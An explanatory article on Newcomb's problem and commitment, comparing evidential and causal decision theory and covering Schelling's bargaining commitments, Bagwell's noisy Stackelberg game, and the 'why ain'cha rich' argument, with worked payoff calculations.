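# Predictors and commitment in Newcomb-like problems: why an agent can gain from being predictable

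## Newcomb's problem, prediction and commitment

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. In it, a predictor forecasts which of two options an agent will choose and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Any party that does this is a predictor, whether it is a person, a machine or an imaginary being. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have since devised many Newcomb-like problems, in which something the agent cares about depends on a forecast of its choice, or merely correlates with its choice, but is not caused by it.

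Newcomb-like problems raise practical as well as theoretical questions. If others can predict what an agent will do and treat it accordingly, the way the agent generally chooses affects what they offer it. An act that looks wasteful at the time may therefore be part of a way of choosing that leaves the agent better off.

### The two boxes

Nozick restated the problem in 1974 as a guest in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. Before the agent chooses, a Being with an excellent record of prediction has studied the agent and forecast the choice. Nozick suggests the Being might be a graduate student from another planet, testing a theory of human psychology. If the Being expected the agent to take only the second box, he put the million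 in it. If he expected the agent to take both boxes, or to let some random event decide, he left it empty. The agent knows all this. Later authors usually make the first box transparent and the second opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) do in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

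The rows of the table support taking one box, because someone who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly find the million there, while someone who takes both will almost certainly find the opaque box empty. But the Being has already acted, and in either column taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers say that taking both boxes dominates, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. Nozick thought both arguments were powerful and that the problem was to explain what is wrong with one of them.

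Nozick said only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the Being, but any calculation needs a number. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defines accuracy, R, as the probability that the forecast is right given whichever act the agent takes. An overall success rate is unsuitable because a predictor can have a high one without any skill. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box.

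### Expected value by evidence and by causes

The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let dollars measure value. The two main theories differ over which probabilities to use as weights.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its taking that act:

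V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the states S the world might be in, here "the million is in the box" and "it is not". P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A in that state. With accuracy R:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At R = 0.9, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. One box has the higher expected value whenever 2R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, or R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the same cutoff and saw no further difficulty. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people, and notes that several recent authors are content with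 an accuracy of 90%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several formulations, of which David Lewis's is the simplest to apply:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. In front of the boxes there are two such hypotheses: the million is there whatever I do, or it is absent whatever I do. The weight P(K) carries no condition on the act. Write m for the agent's probability that the million is there:

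U(one box) = m × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = m × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two boxes come out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of m, and R does not appear at all.

Nozick uses an example about inheritance to explain why the condition should be left out even though the agent's act is such good evidence about the box. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One carried a gene that kills in the mid-thirties and also inclines people to scholarship; the other did not. The son would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because he reasons that choosing an academic life would be a sign of the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice changes what the son should believe about his father but has no effect on who his father is. By the same standard, an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind gets good news about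 the opaque box but does not change its contents.

As Nozick acknowledged, the parallel is strong but not decisive, because whatever makes Newcomb's case harder than the case of the gene might also be a reason to decide it differently. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the column, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare the payoffs available to one person. Nozick replied that this doesn't settle the question, since the agent still has to decide which probabilities apply to its own case. One-boxers point out that they are the ones who end up with the millions.

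More philosophers favour two boxes than one, but neither choice has a majority. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of 1,071 respondents on Newcomb's problem, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% favoured one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists are far less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis, finds that 73% of the 48 surveyed favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Gardner's readers preferred one box. Of the first 148 who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 both, though readers who chose to write to a magazine about a paradox are hardly a representative sample.

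### When the agent can see the million

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent looks into both boxes before choosing. Neal reports that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely regard taking both boxes as rational here. Taking both was already rational under CDT, and it becomes rational under EDT because the choice no longer gives the agent evidence about what the boxes contain. An agent who sees the million assigns it probability 1 whichever act it considers, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000.

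Something close to this can happen even when the box is opaque. Neal discusses a published vignette in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is one, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Neal therefore counts a case as a genuine Newcomb's problem only if nothing the agent privately knows changes its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given either act.

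The transparent version also needs a more careful statement of what the predictor forecasts. Neal points out that no forecast can be right about someone who takes both boxes on seeing the million and one box on seeing none, and that any forecast is right about someone who takes one box on seeing the million and both on seeing none. These problems go away if the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing the million, and fills the box only if the agent would then leave the $1,000.

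We then evaluate the agent's policy, a rule that says what it does for each thing it might observe. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9. An agent who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, and take both boxes on seeing none, has a 90% chance of $1,000,000 and a 10% chance of $1,000, which averages $900,100. An agent who takes both boxes whatever it sees has a 10% chance of $1,001,000 and a 90% chance of $1,000, which averages $101,000. Before the agent learns which situation it is in, the first policy is better by $799,100, and decision theorists call it ex ante optimal. Once the agent sees the million, following that policy means giving up $1,000. Both calculations are correct, but the second holds the contents of the boxes fixed, while the first lets the chance of finding the million depend on the policy.

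### Committing before the forecast

Suppose now that the agent hears about the boxes before the predictor studies it. The agent could then make a commitment, which is an earlier step that removes or settles a later choice. For instance, it could give a lawyer irrevocable instructions to collect only the opaque box. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this "binding" and describes the bound agent as an automaton that carries out a plan. He says it is "uncontroversial" that anyone who can bind themselves to one box before the prediction should do so.

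Before the forecast, CDT also recommends committing to take only one box, because the commitment helps cause the forecast. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, an agent that has committed itself gets the million with probability 0.9, while an agent that remains uncommitted and will take both boxes gets it with probability 0.1. Their expected values are $900,000 and $101,000, respectively. A follower of CDT therefore makes the same calculation before the forecast that a follower of EDT makes in front of the boxes.

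The agreement holds only if the predictor can detect the commitment before making the forecast. A commitment that comes later, or that the predictor can't detect, loses the agent $1,000 and gains nothing. A passing resolution doesn't work either. Some of Gardner's correspondents said that if the predictor had not yet decided, they would try to settle on one box, and a few hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

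The dispute remains over agents that made no commitment, whether because they had no warning, had no means, or neglected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the causal theorist's position by distinguishing an assessment of the agent from an assessment of the act. On this view, one may fault the agent for arriving unprepared, but taking both boxes is still rational given the agent's circumstances, even if they result from its own past mistakes. It can therefore be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act itself is not rational. Schwarz similarly holds that a rational agent might end up taking one box because it has bound itself, but could not rationally *decide* to.

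Others hold that if a commitment would have been worth making, the agent should act as though it had made it. This reason for taking one box differs from EDT's, and the two lead to different choices in the transparent version of the problem. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers among his students reasoned as EDT requires. They argued from the value of being committed, and many of them accepted, after some discussion, that their argument also meant leaving the $1,000 when they could see the million. Updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, both proposed this century, turn versions of this argument into general rules.

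| | Commit before the forecast, if possible? | Opaque box, no commitment | Million in view, no commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| EDT (R above 0.5005) | Yes | One box | Two boxes |
| Acting as if committed | Yes | One box | One box |

### When a readable disposition pays

Nothing in the case for commitment depends on boxes. Let another party decide whether to trust the agent, and let its trust be worth B to the agent. Acting as trusted costs the agent c when the time comes. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way, which others may detect; let p be the chance of trust if the agent will keep faith, and q the chance of trust if it will not. The faithful agent expects pB − c and the faithless one expects qB. The faithful disposition therefore pays when

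B × (p − q) > c

In Newcomb's problem the predictor trusts the agent by filling the box, so B is $1,000,000 and c is the $1,000 left behind. The chance of trust is R for a one-boxer and 1 − R for a two-boxer. The condition becomes 1,000,000 × (2R − 1) > 1,000, which again gives R > 0.5005. At R = 0.9 the left side is $800,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis wrote the one-boxer's condition in the same form without assuming that the predictor is equally accurate for both acts. The agent's confidence that the million is there must be higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than .001, which is c divided by B.

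The value of keeping faith depends on p − q, which measures how readable the agent is, and not on the general level of trust. A party that trusts everyone gives the agent no reason to keep faith. One that trusts 30% of the faithful and 10% of the faithless makes faithfulness worth 0.2 × B. The readability required depends on the stakes. Neal notes that if the million were only ten times the sure sum, the required accuracy would rise to 0.55. Once c is as large as B, no degree of readability is enough for the agent to gain from keeping faith.

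Often the agent bears the cost only if the other party trusts it. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that sees no million need not give up the thousand. The expected cost is then pc, and the condition becomes B × (p − q) > pc, which is slightly easier to meet. With Newcomb's numbers, the predictor's accuracy must exceed about 0.50025.

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the inequality when the agent chooses. Before the forecast, a causal theorist can accept p and q as effects of having one disposition or the other. Once she is in front of the boxes, she replaces both with the same number, m, because nothing she does now changes the chance that the million is there. The left side is then zero, so she never gains by keeping her commitment. An evidential theorist keeps p and q unchanged until she sees inside the box.

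There is also no guarantee that p is larger than q. Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people she expects to take two boxes in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. Everyone who meets this demon does best to take both boxes, which gives $1,000 to those with a one-boxing disposition and $1,001,000 to the others. Schwarz argues that an agent who binds itself in general, without knowing whom it will meet, is betting on which sort of predictor is more common. One reader replied that people reward trustworthiness all the time and vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz granted that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money or years in prison, but observed that real people also care about their integrity and reputation. For such people, c may be zero or less, and keeping faith is then worthwhile even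 without a predictor.

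## From 1956: commitments that another player can observe

More than a decade before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, economists had explained how a person can gain by giving up options. In their examples, the other party sees that the agent has bound itself and then chooses its own best response, with no need for a predictor like Nozick's Being.

### The house buyer's bet

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how a buyer and a seller settle on a price when both would prefer any price within a range to no sale. Each would concede rather than lose the sale and knows the other would too, so neither has to accept any particular price in the range. Schelling argued that either party can end the haggling by a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he got the idea in graduate school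 while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory, and then saw it in practice continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000. He can announce that he will go no higher, but the announcement is false and the seller has no reason to believe it. He could make it true by moving his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then the lower price would gain him nothing. Schelling's solution is a bet in which the buyer makes an enforceable, publicly recorded agreement with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would have left him $3,000 better off without the bet, but with it he would be $2,000 worse off, so he would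 walk away. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she sells at that price, and the buyer never pays the forfeit. The forfeit has to be large enough, because with only $3,000 at stake he would still pay up to $17,000.

Schelling stressed that a buyer's means of making such a commitment depend on laws and institutions. Where courts don't enforce bets, the buyer might send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 can persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2. Management can then see that the leaders would lose their posts if they gave way.

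The commitment also has to remain binding. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the third party accepts, the bargaining is back where it started. Schelling suggested betting with many people, since bringing them all into the negotiation might cost too much. A commitment can also be partial, ruling out some acts without settling on one. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study a party who can confine herself to one of several adjoining ranges of action. They find that her payoff lies between what she would get with no commitment and with full commitment.

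Finally, the other side has to learn of the commitment. Schelling called an unseen commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility". A union that stakes its reputation on a demand needs outsiders to know both what it asked for and what it accepted, so it can't commit this way in secret talks. Even a visible commitment can fail if the other side has already made one. If a buyer and seller bargain by letter and each signs a final offer before receiving the other's, there is no sale.

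CDT recommends making the bet and, once it is in place, walking away from a price of $17,000, because the bet has changed what that act causes. The harder case is a buyer who has made no bet and has merely resolved not to go above $16,000. Schelling also considered this case, and asked whether, if the seller gives in, the buyer has fooled her, has convinced her of the truth, or didn't know himself what he would do if the tactic failed. Schelling thought "bluffing" did not adequately describe what had happened. If the seller holds out instead, CDT recommends that the buyer drop his resolve and take the $3,000 gain, so a seller who knows that he follows CDT will hold out.

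### A game with a leader and a follower

The standard model of observed commitment is older than Schelling's essay. As Huck and Müller (1998) recount in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Heinrich von Stackelberg first showed the advantage of moving first in 1934, for two firms choosing how much to produce. If one firm (the leader) fixes a large output and the other (the follower) sees it, the follower does best to produce less. Economists call this result the Stackelberg outcome, and the result of simultaneous choices the Cournot outcome.

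The economist Kyle Bagwell used a small version of the model in 1995, and *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016) reproduces the payoffs. Each player chooses S, the Stackelberg act, or C, the Cournot act. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

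Suppose first that they choose at the same time. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets 1 more from C than from S, so he plays C. The follower can work this out, so she also plays C, which gives her 4 instead of 3. The leader gets 4 as well. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Now suppose the leader moves first and the follower sees his move. If he plays C, she plays C and he gets 4 as before. If he plays S, she compares 2 with 1 and plays S, and he gets 5. The leader gains 1 by committing to an act that is worse for him in both columns. The follower's payoff falls from 4 to 2, so being able to observe him hurts her.

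The leader's payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If the follower plays S, the leader is better off by 2 whatever he does himself, and playing S lowers his own payoff by 1, so B is 2 and c is 1 in the readability condition, B × (p − q) > c. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the leader acts before the follower replies and his act helps to cause the reply, so a leader who uses CDT plays S. If the same reply depended on a forecast made before he acted, he would play C.

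### A follower who ignores what she sees

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. He kept the first assumption but let the follower see only a signal, s or c, which matches the leader's act with probability R whichever act the leader takes. He found that the leader's advantage disappears if R is even slightly below 1, as long as neither player randomises.

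The reason is what the follower believes before she sees the signal. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. If there were, the follower would know his strategy, so she would treat the signal c as an error and play S whatever the signal. The leader could then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. If the leader always plays C, she ignores the signal and plays C, and he has no reason to change. This is the Cournot equilibrium, the only one in pure strategies, and the leader gets 4. His payoff drops from 5 to 4 however rare the errors are.

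A small fee for observing the leader's action can have the same effect as noise, because a follower who is already sure what she would see has no reason to pay it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a fee makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the action at all.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which a player randomises between acts with fixed probabilities. They showed that when the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. In this equilibrium the leader usually plays S but sometimes plays C, which gives the follower a reason to use the signal.

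The follower gains 1 by matching the leader's act, whichever it is, so after the signal c she is willing to randomise only if the two acts are equally likely. Let x be the probability that the leader plays S. The probability that the leader plays S and the signal is wrongly c is x(1 − R), and the probability that the leader plays C and the signal is correctly c is (1 − x)R. These are equal when x = R. The leader therefore deviates to C with probability 1 − R, which is the signal's error rate.

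The leader, in turn, randomises only if S and C pay him the same. Let the follower play S after every s signal, and with probability y after a c signal. She then plays S with probability p = R + (1 − R)y if he has played S, and with probability q = (1 − R) + Ry if he has played C. His expected payoffs are 3 + 2p from S and 4 + 2q from C. They are equal when p − q = 1/2, which gives

y = (4R − 3) / (4R − 2)

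| R | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal c | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 16.7% | 4.67 |

As R approaches 1, the leader's payoff approaches the 5 he would get with perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that for signals better than chance this equilibrium exists only if R is at least 3/4. The readability condition gives the same threshold. With B = 2 and c = 1, the follower's chance of playing S must be at least one half higher when the leader has played S than when he has not. The largest difference possible is 2R − 1, when the follower always acts on the signal, and this is at least one half only if R is at least 3/4.

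### Which equilibrium to expect

At R = 0.99 the game has three equilibria: the Cournot one, one close to Stackelberg, and a third in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium close to Stackelberg. The general result is weaker with more than two players. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that, barring coincidences among the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation remains approximately possible when there is a little noise.

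A serious argument for the Cournot equilibrium is that with noise it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing strategy alone, whereas players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between the acts they randomise over. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, used slightly different payoffs and modelled populations of players who gradually shift towards strategies that do well. Nearly all the processes they studied could end at the Cournot equilibrium, and in typical cases they could end nowhere else. Only one process led only to the Stackelberg outcome, and it required players to have information that Oechssler and Schlag considered somewhat unrealistic.

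Huck and Müller tested the question on 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin. They gave 40 a perfect signal, 40 a signal with 1% errors and 40 a signal with 10% errors, and had them play five rounds for money, with a new partner each time. In the noisy versions, the leader put his choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip to determine whether the signal on the outside would be correct. With 1% errors, the number of leaders playing S rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% errors, it rose from 7 to 14. In a further ten-round session with 10% errors and 11 leaders, the number playing S rose from 3 in the first round to 9 in each of the last three.

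Unlike Bagwell's follower, the followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the act, and only 16 of the 212 who saw an s signal replied with C. Leaders noticed this and learned to play S. The experiment is good evidence that people can keep the advantage of moving first despite some noise. It is much weaker evidence that they were playing the particular mixed equilibrium, because c signals became too rare to show how followers responded to them. Ten rounds are also too few to test predictions about where a population ends up in the long run.

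### Accuracy as an assumption and as a result

Newcomb's problem rules out a follower who ignores her evidence, because its predictor is equally accurate about either choice. When Bagwell's follower is certain of S, she is always right about a leader who plays S and always wrong about one who plays C. She resembles the predictor who forecasts "both" for everyone.

In the equilibrium close to Stackelberg, the follower responds to her evidence, but only as much as her own interests require. With a signal that is 99% accurate, she plays S 99.5% of the time when the leader has played S and 49.5% of the time when he has played C. The difference is exactly one half, which is c divided by B, so the leader expects the same payoff from S as from C. If she always acted on the signal, as Newcomb's predictor in effect does, the difference would be 0.98, and the leader would expect 4.98 from S and 4.02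 from C.

This limits how far conclusions from Newcomb's problem apply to dealings between people with their own interests. The readability condition takes p and q as given, but when the forecaster is another player, they depend on what she already expects and on what she gains by checking. For keeping faith to be worthwhile, the signal must be accurate and the agent must have some reason to think the other party will act on it. That reason may be habit, as it seems to have been in Berlin. It may also come from the other party's freedom to decide how closely to look. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

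### When being predictable hurts

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. One player, the leader, wins $1 from the other, the follower, if the coins differ and loses $1 to her if they match. When they play simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads half the time, and each breaks even on average. If the leader instead visibly commits to heads, the follower also plays heads and the leader loses $1.

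Accurate prediction hurts him in the same way. If he chooses a side and she predicts it with accuracy R, he expects (1 − R) − R = 1 − 2R dollars. At R = 0.9 he loses 80 cents a round on average, and at R = 0.5, when she is only guessing, he breaks even. He loses whenever she is right, so he doesn't want her to foresee either choice. Being predictable helps an agent only if there is some act he wants the other player to foresee and reply to. In Bagwell's game that act is S, because the follower's best reply to S gives the leader more than he gets when she expects C.

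The leader in matching pennies can still reveal his strategy to the follower without expecting to lose money, if he plays heads and tails with equal probability. Suppose he commits to playing heads with probability h, and she learns h but doesn't see the coin. She picks the likelier side, so his expected loss is |2h − 1| dollars, which is zero when h = 1/2.

### Committing to odds

A leader who commits to probabilities in this way can gain as well as avoid a loss. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analyse games in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy and the follower chooses a best reply to it without seeing which act is drawn. Since there may be several equilibria, they compare sets of payoffs. The leader's payoffs from commitment are, as a set, at least as high as his payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game and in its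 correlated equilibria, where the players coordinate through random signals.

In Bagwell's game, suppose the leader commits to playing S with probability 0.51 and C with probability 0.49, and the follower observes those odds. She expects 2.49 from S and 2.47 from C, so she plays S. The leader then expects 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 6 = 5.49, compared with 5 from committing to S. The follower also gains, expecting 2.49 instead of 2. As the probability of S falls towards one half, the leader's expected payoff rises towards 5.5. Below one half, the follower switches to C, and the leader expects less than 4, or exactly 4 if he never plays S.

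The best commitment is also mixed in many other games. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, in two-player games that lack a certain kind of tie, if the best commitment is a pure strategy, that strategy and the follower's best reply form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. So a leader who can do better than every such equilibrium must randomise to gain the most from committing.

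The same device would benefit an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor filled the box for anyone more likely than not to take only that box. An agent whose probability of taking only that box was just above one half would find $1,000,000 in it and would also take the $1,000 about half the time, averaging roughly $1,000,500. Nozick's rule against letting a random event decide the choice prevents this.

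Committing to odds is harder than committing to an act. When the leader's draw in Bagwell's game comes up S, he would rather play C, since the follower can't see the draw and will play S anyway. A single play of C does not show that he cheated, because the odds allow for it. The follower needs to inspect the randomising device or watch a long run of plays before she can trust the stated odds. Under CDT, the leader should commit to the odds beforehand but, if nothing holds him to them, ignore every draw that comes up S.

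## From 1978: do the agents who end up richer choose more rationally?

An agent that follows CDT and has made no commitment ends up with less money, on average, in Newcomb's problem than an agent that follows EDT, and both can foresee this. By 1981, one-boxers were taunting two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They meant that one-boxing must be rational because one-boxers reliably end up richer.

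This argument is easy to state in a way that assumes its conclusion. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers the premise that the rational act is the one whose choosers get the highest average return. That average is EDT's expected value, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept the premise. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT's advice is better. A causal theorist can then accept the difference in wealth and explain it another way.

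### Rewards for predicted irrationality

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper offered such an explanation in 1978, in an early statement of CDT. They wrote that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people he expects to act irrationally, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis took the same position in 1981. On this view, one-boxers get their million because of the forecast, and a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has still taken all the money there was.

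Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Any act that CDT forbids is irrational by CDT's own standard. A follower of EDT will answer that an act predictably rewarded in advance can't be irrational, because the predictable reward is what makes it rational. To make progress, the causal theorist needs an independent reason for ignoring the winnings.

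Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor rewards agents for predicted one-boxing, whatever their reasons and whether or not one-boxing is rational, so the predictor does not reward irrationality as such. Greene thinks causal theorists should simply accept that rational agents do worse in this problem.

Lewis looked for a reverse case, in which followers of EDT knew that the act they thought irrational would bring a rich reward. As Wells recounts, Lewis concluded that there couldn't be one, because once followers of EDT are certain that an act comes with a rich reward, EDT recommends that act.

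### When followers of both theories end up poor

Gibbard and Harper found that EDT's followers also end up poor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Followers of both theories take both boxes, so they usually get only $1,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million usually get the million. If winnings show which theory is rational, they count against EDT here just as they do against CDT in the original problem.

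Meacham thinks one could respond either by no longer judging theories by winnings or by being dissatisfied with both EDT and CDT. Neither response helps someone who wants to use the argument to defend EDT against CDT.

Wells describes a variant in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If she pays, she will take only the opaque box, which is evidence that it holds the million. At an accuracy of 0.9, her expected values are $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 minus the fee if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Paying to avoid free information is strange, but if the fee is small, she still ends up far richer than a follower of CDT, who looks and takes both boxes.

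### Betting on baseball

In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which followers of CDT seem to end up richer. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on one team each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

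| | Result if told "you will win" | Result if told "you will lose" | Average per game if the agent always bets this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 | −$0.70 |

A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. Over ten games she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down. A follower of CDT reasons that the announcement has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees every time. She can expect nine wins and one loss, which leaves her $7 up.

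Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that this comparison mixes two points of view, and that EDT recommends the bet with the higher expected payoff from each. Before the announcement, Yankees bettors can be expected to do better, and EDT recommends betting on the Yankees. After the announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same announcement, Red Sox bettors do $1 better. Red Sox bettors do worse overall only because most of them are told that they will lose.

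This answers the charge that EDT recommends a bet that is worse by its own calculation. But a follower of EDT can still foresee losing $7 over the series, and she would pay a small fee beforehand to silence the predictor.

Wells shows, however, that a follower of CDT who can foresee her own choices would pay as well. If y is her probability that the Yankees will win, CDT values a bet on the Yankees at 3y − 2 dollars and a bet on the Red Sox at 2 − 3y, so she prefers the Yankees only if y is above 2/3. Suppose she hears that she will lose. If she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that they will probably lose, so CDT favours the Red Sox. If she becomes confident that she will bet on the Red Sox, CDT favours the Yankees again. She can't count on betting on the Yankees every time, so the $7 gain is secure only if she has no beliefs about which bet she will make,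 an assumption that Arntzenius acknowledged in a footnote.

Foreknowledge of this sort may therefore be a problem for CDT too. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that the problem is not new. On Gallow's account, some of the supposed problems are not real, and the rest are either older problems in another form or problems for theories of what it means to suppose that one acts differently.

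### Whether the agents had equal opportunities

Wells defends the causal theorist's explanation of the one-boxers' wealth with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be much richer because they more often find a million dollars in the box, but they gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. Wells thinks the same explanation applies if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

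EDT recommends different choices in the two cases. People know the colour of their own eyes, so taking one box gives them no further evidence about the observer's judgement, and EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the scan. The comparison shows that wealth can be a misleading sign of rationality, but a one-boxer can deny that it misleads in Newcomb's problem.

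*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* gives another argument against the appeal to opportunities. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to make a person act in a certain way but never intervenes, because the person acts that way anyway. Advocates of these cases usually claim that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts that claim cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get more than $1,000.

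Wells thinks that agents' average winnings still reflect how well they choose if the agents have had equal opportunities. He therefore constructs a case in which opportunities are equal and EDT's followers do worse.

A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000 in a box. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light. He turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects the agent to take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and he expects the agent to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set it. The agent may look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

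If the predictor is infallible, EDT assigns these expected values, before any fee for not looking:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If the agent pays, the predictor expected it to pay, and he would have turned the light off if the box had held the bill. So the box must hold the cheque, and the agent clears $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, the predictor expected that, and he would have turned the light on for every cheque and for half of the bills. The chance of a cheque is then 2/3, so the box is worth $2,667. Similar reasoning favours paying when the light is off. Wells shows that EDT recommends the same choices if the predictor is only 99% accurate.

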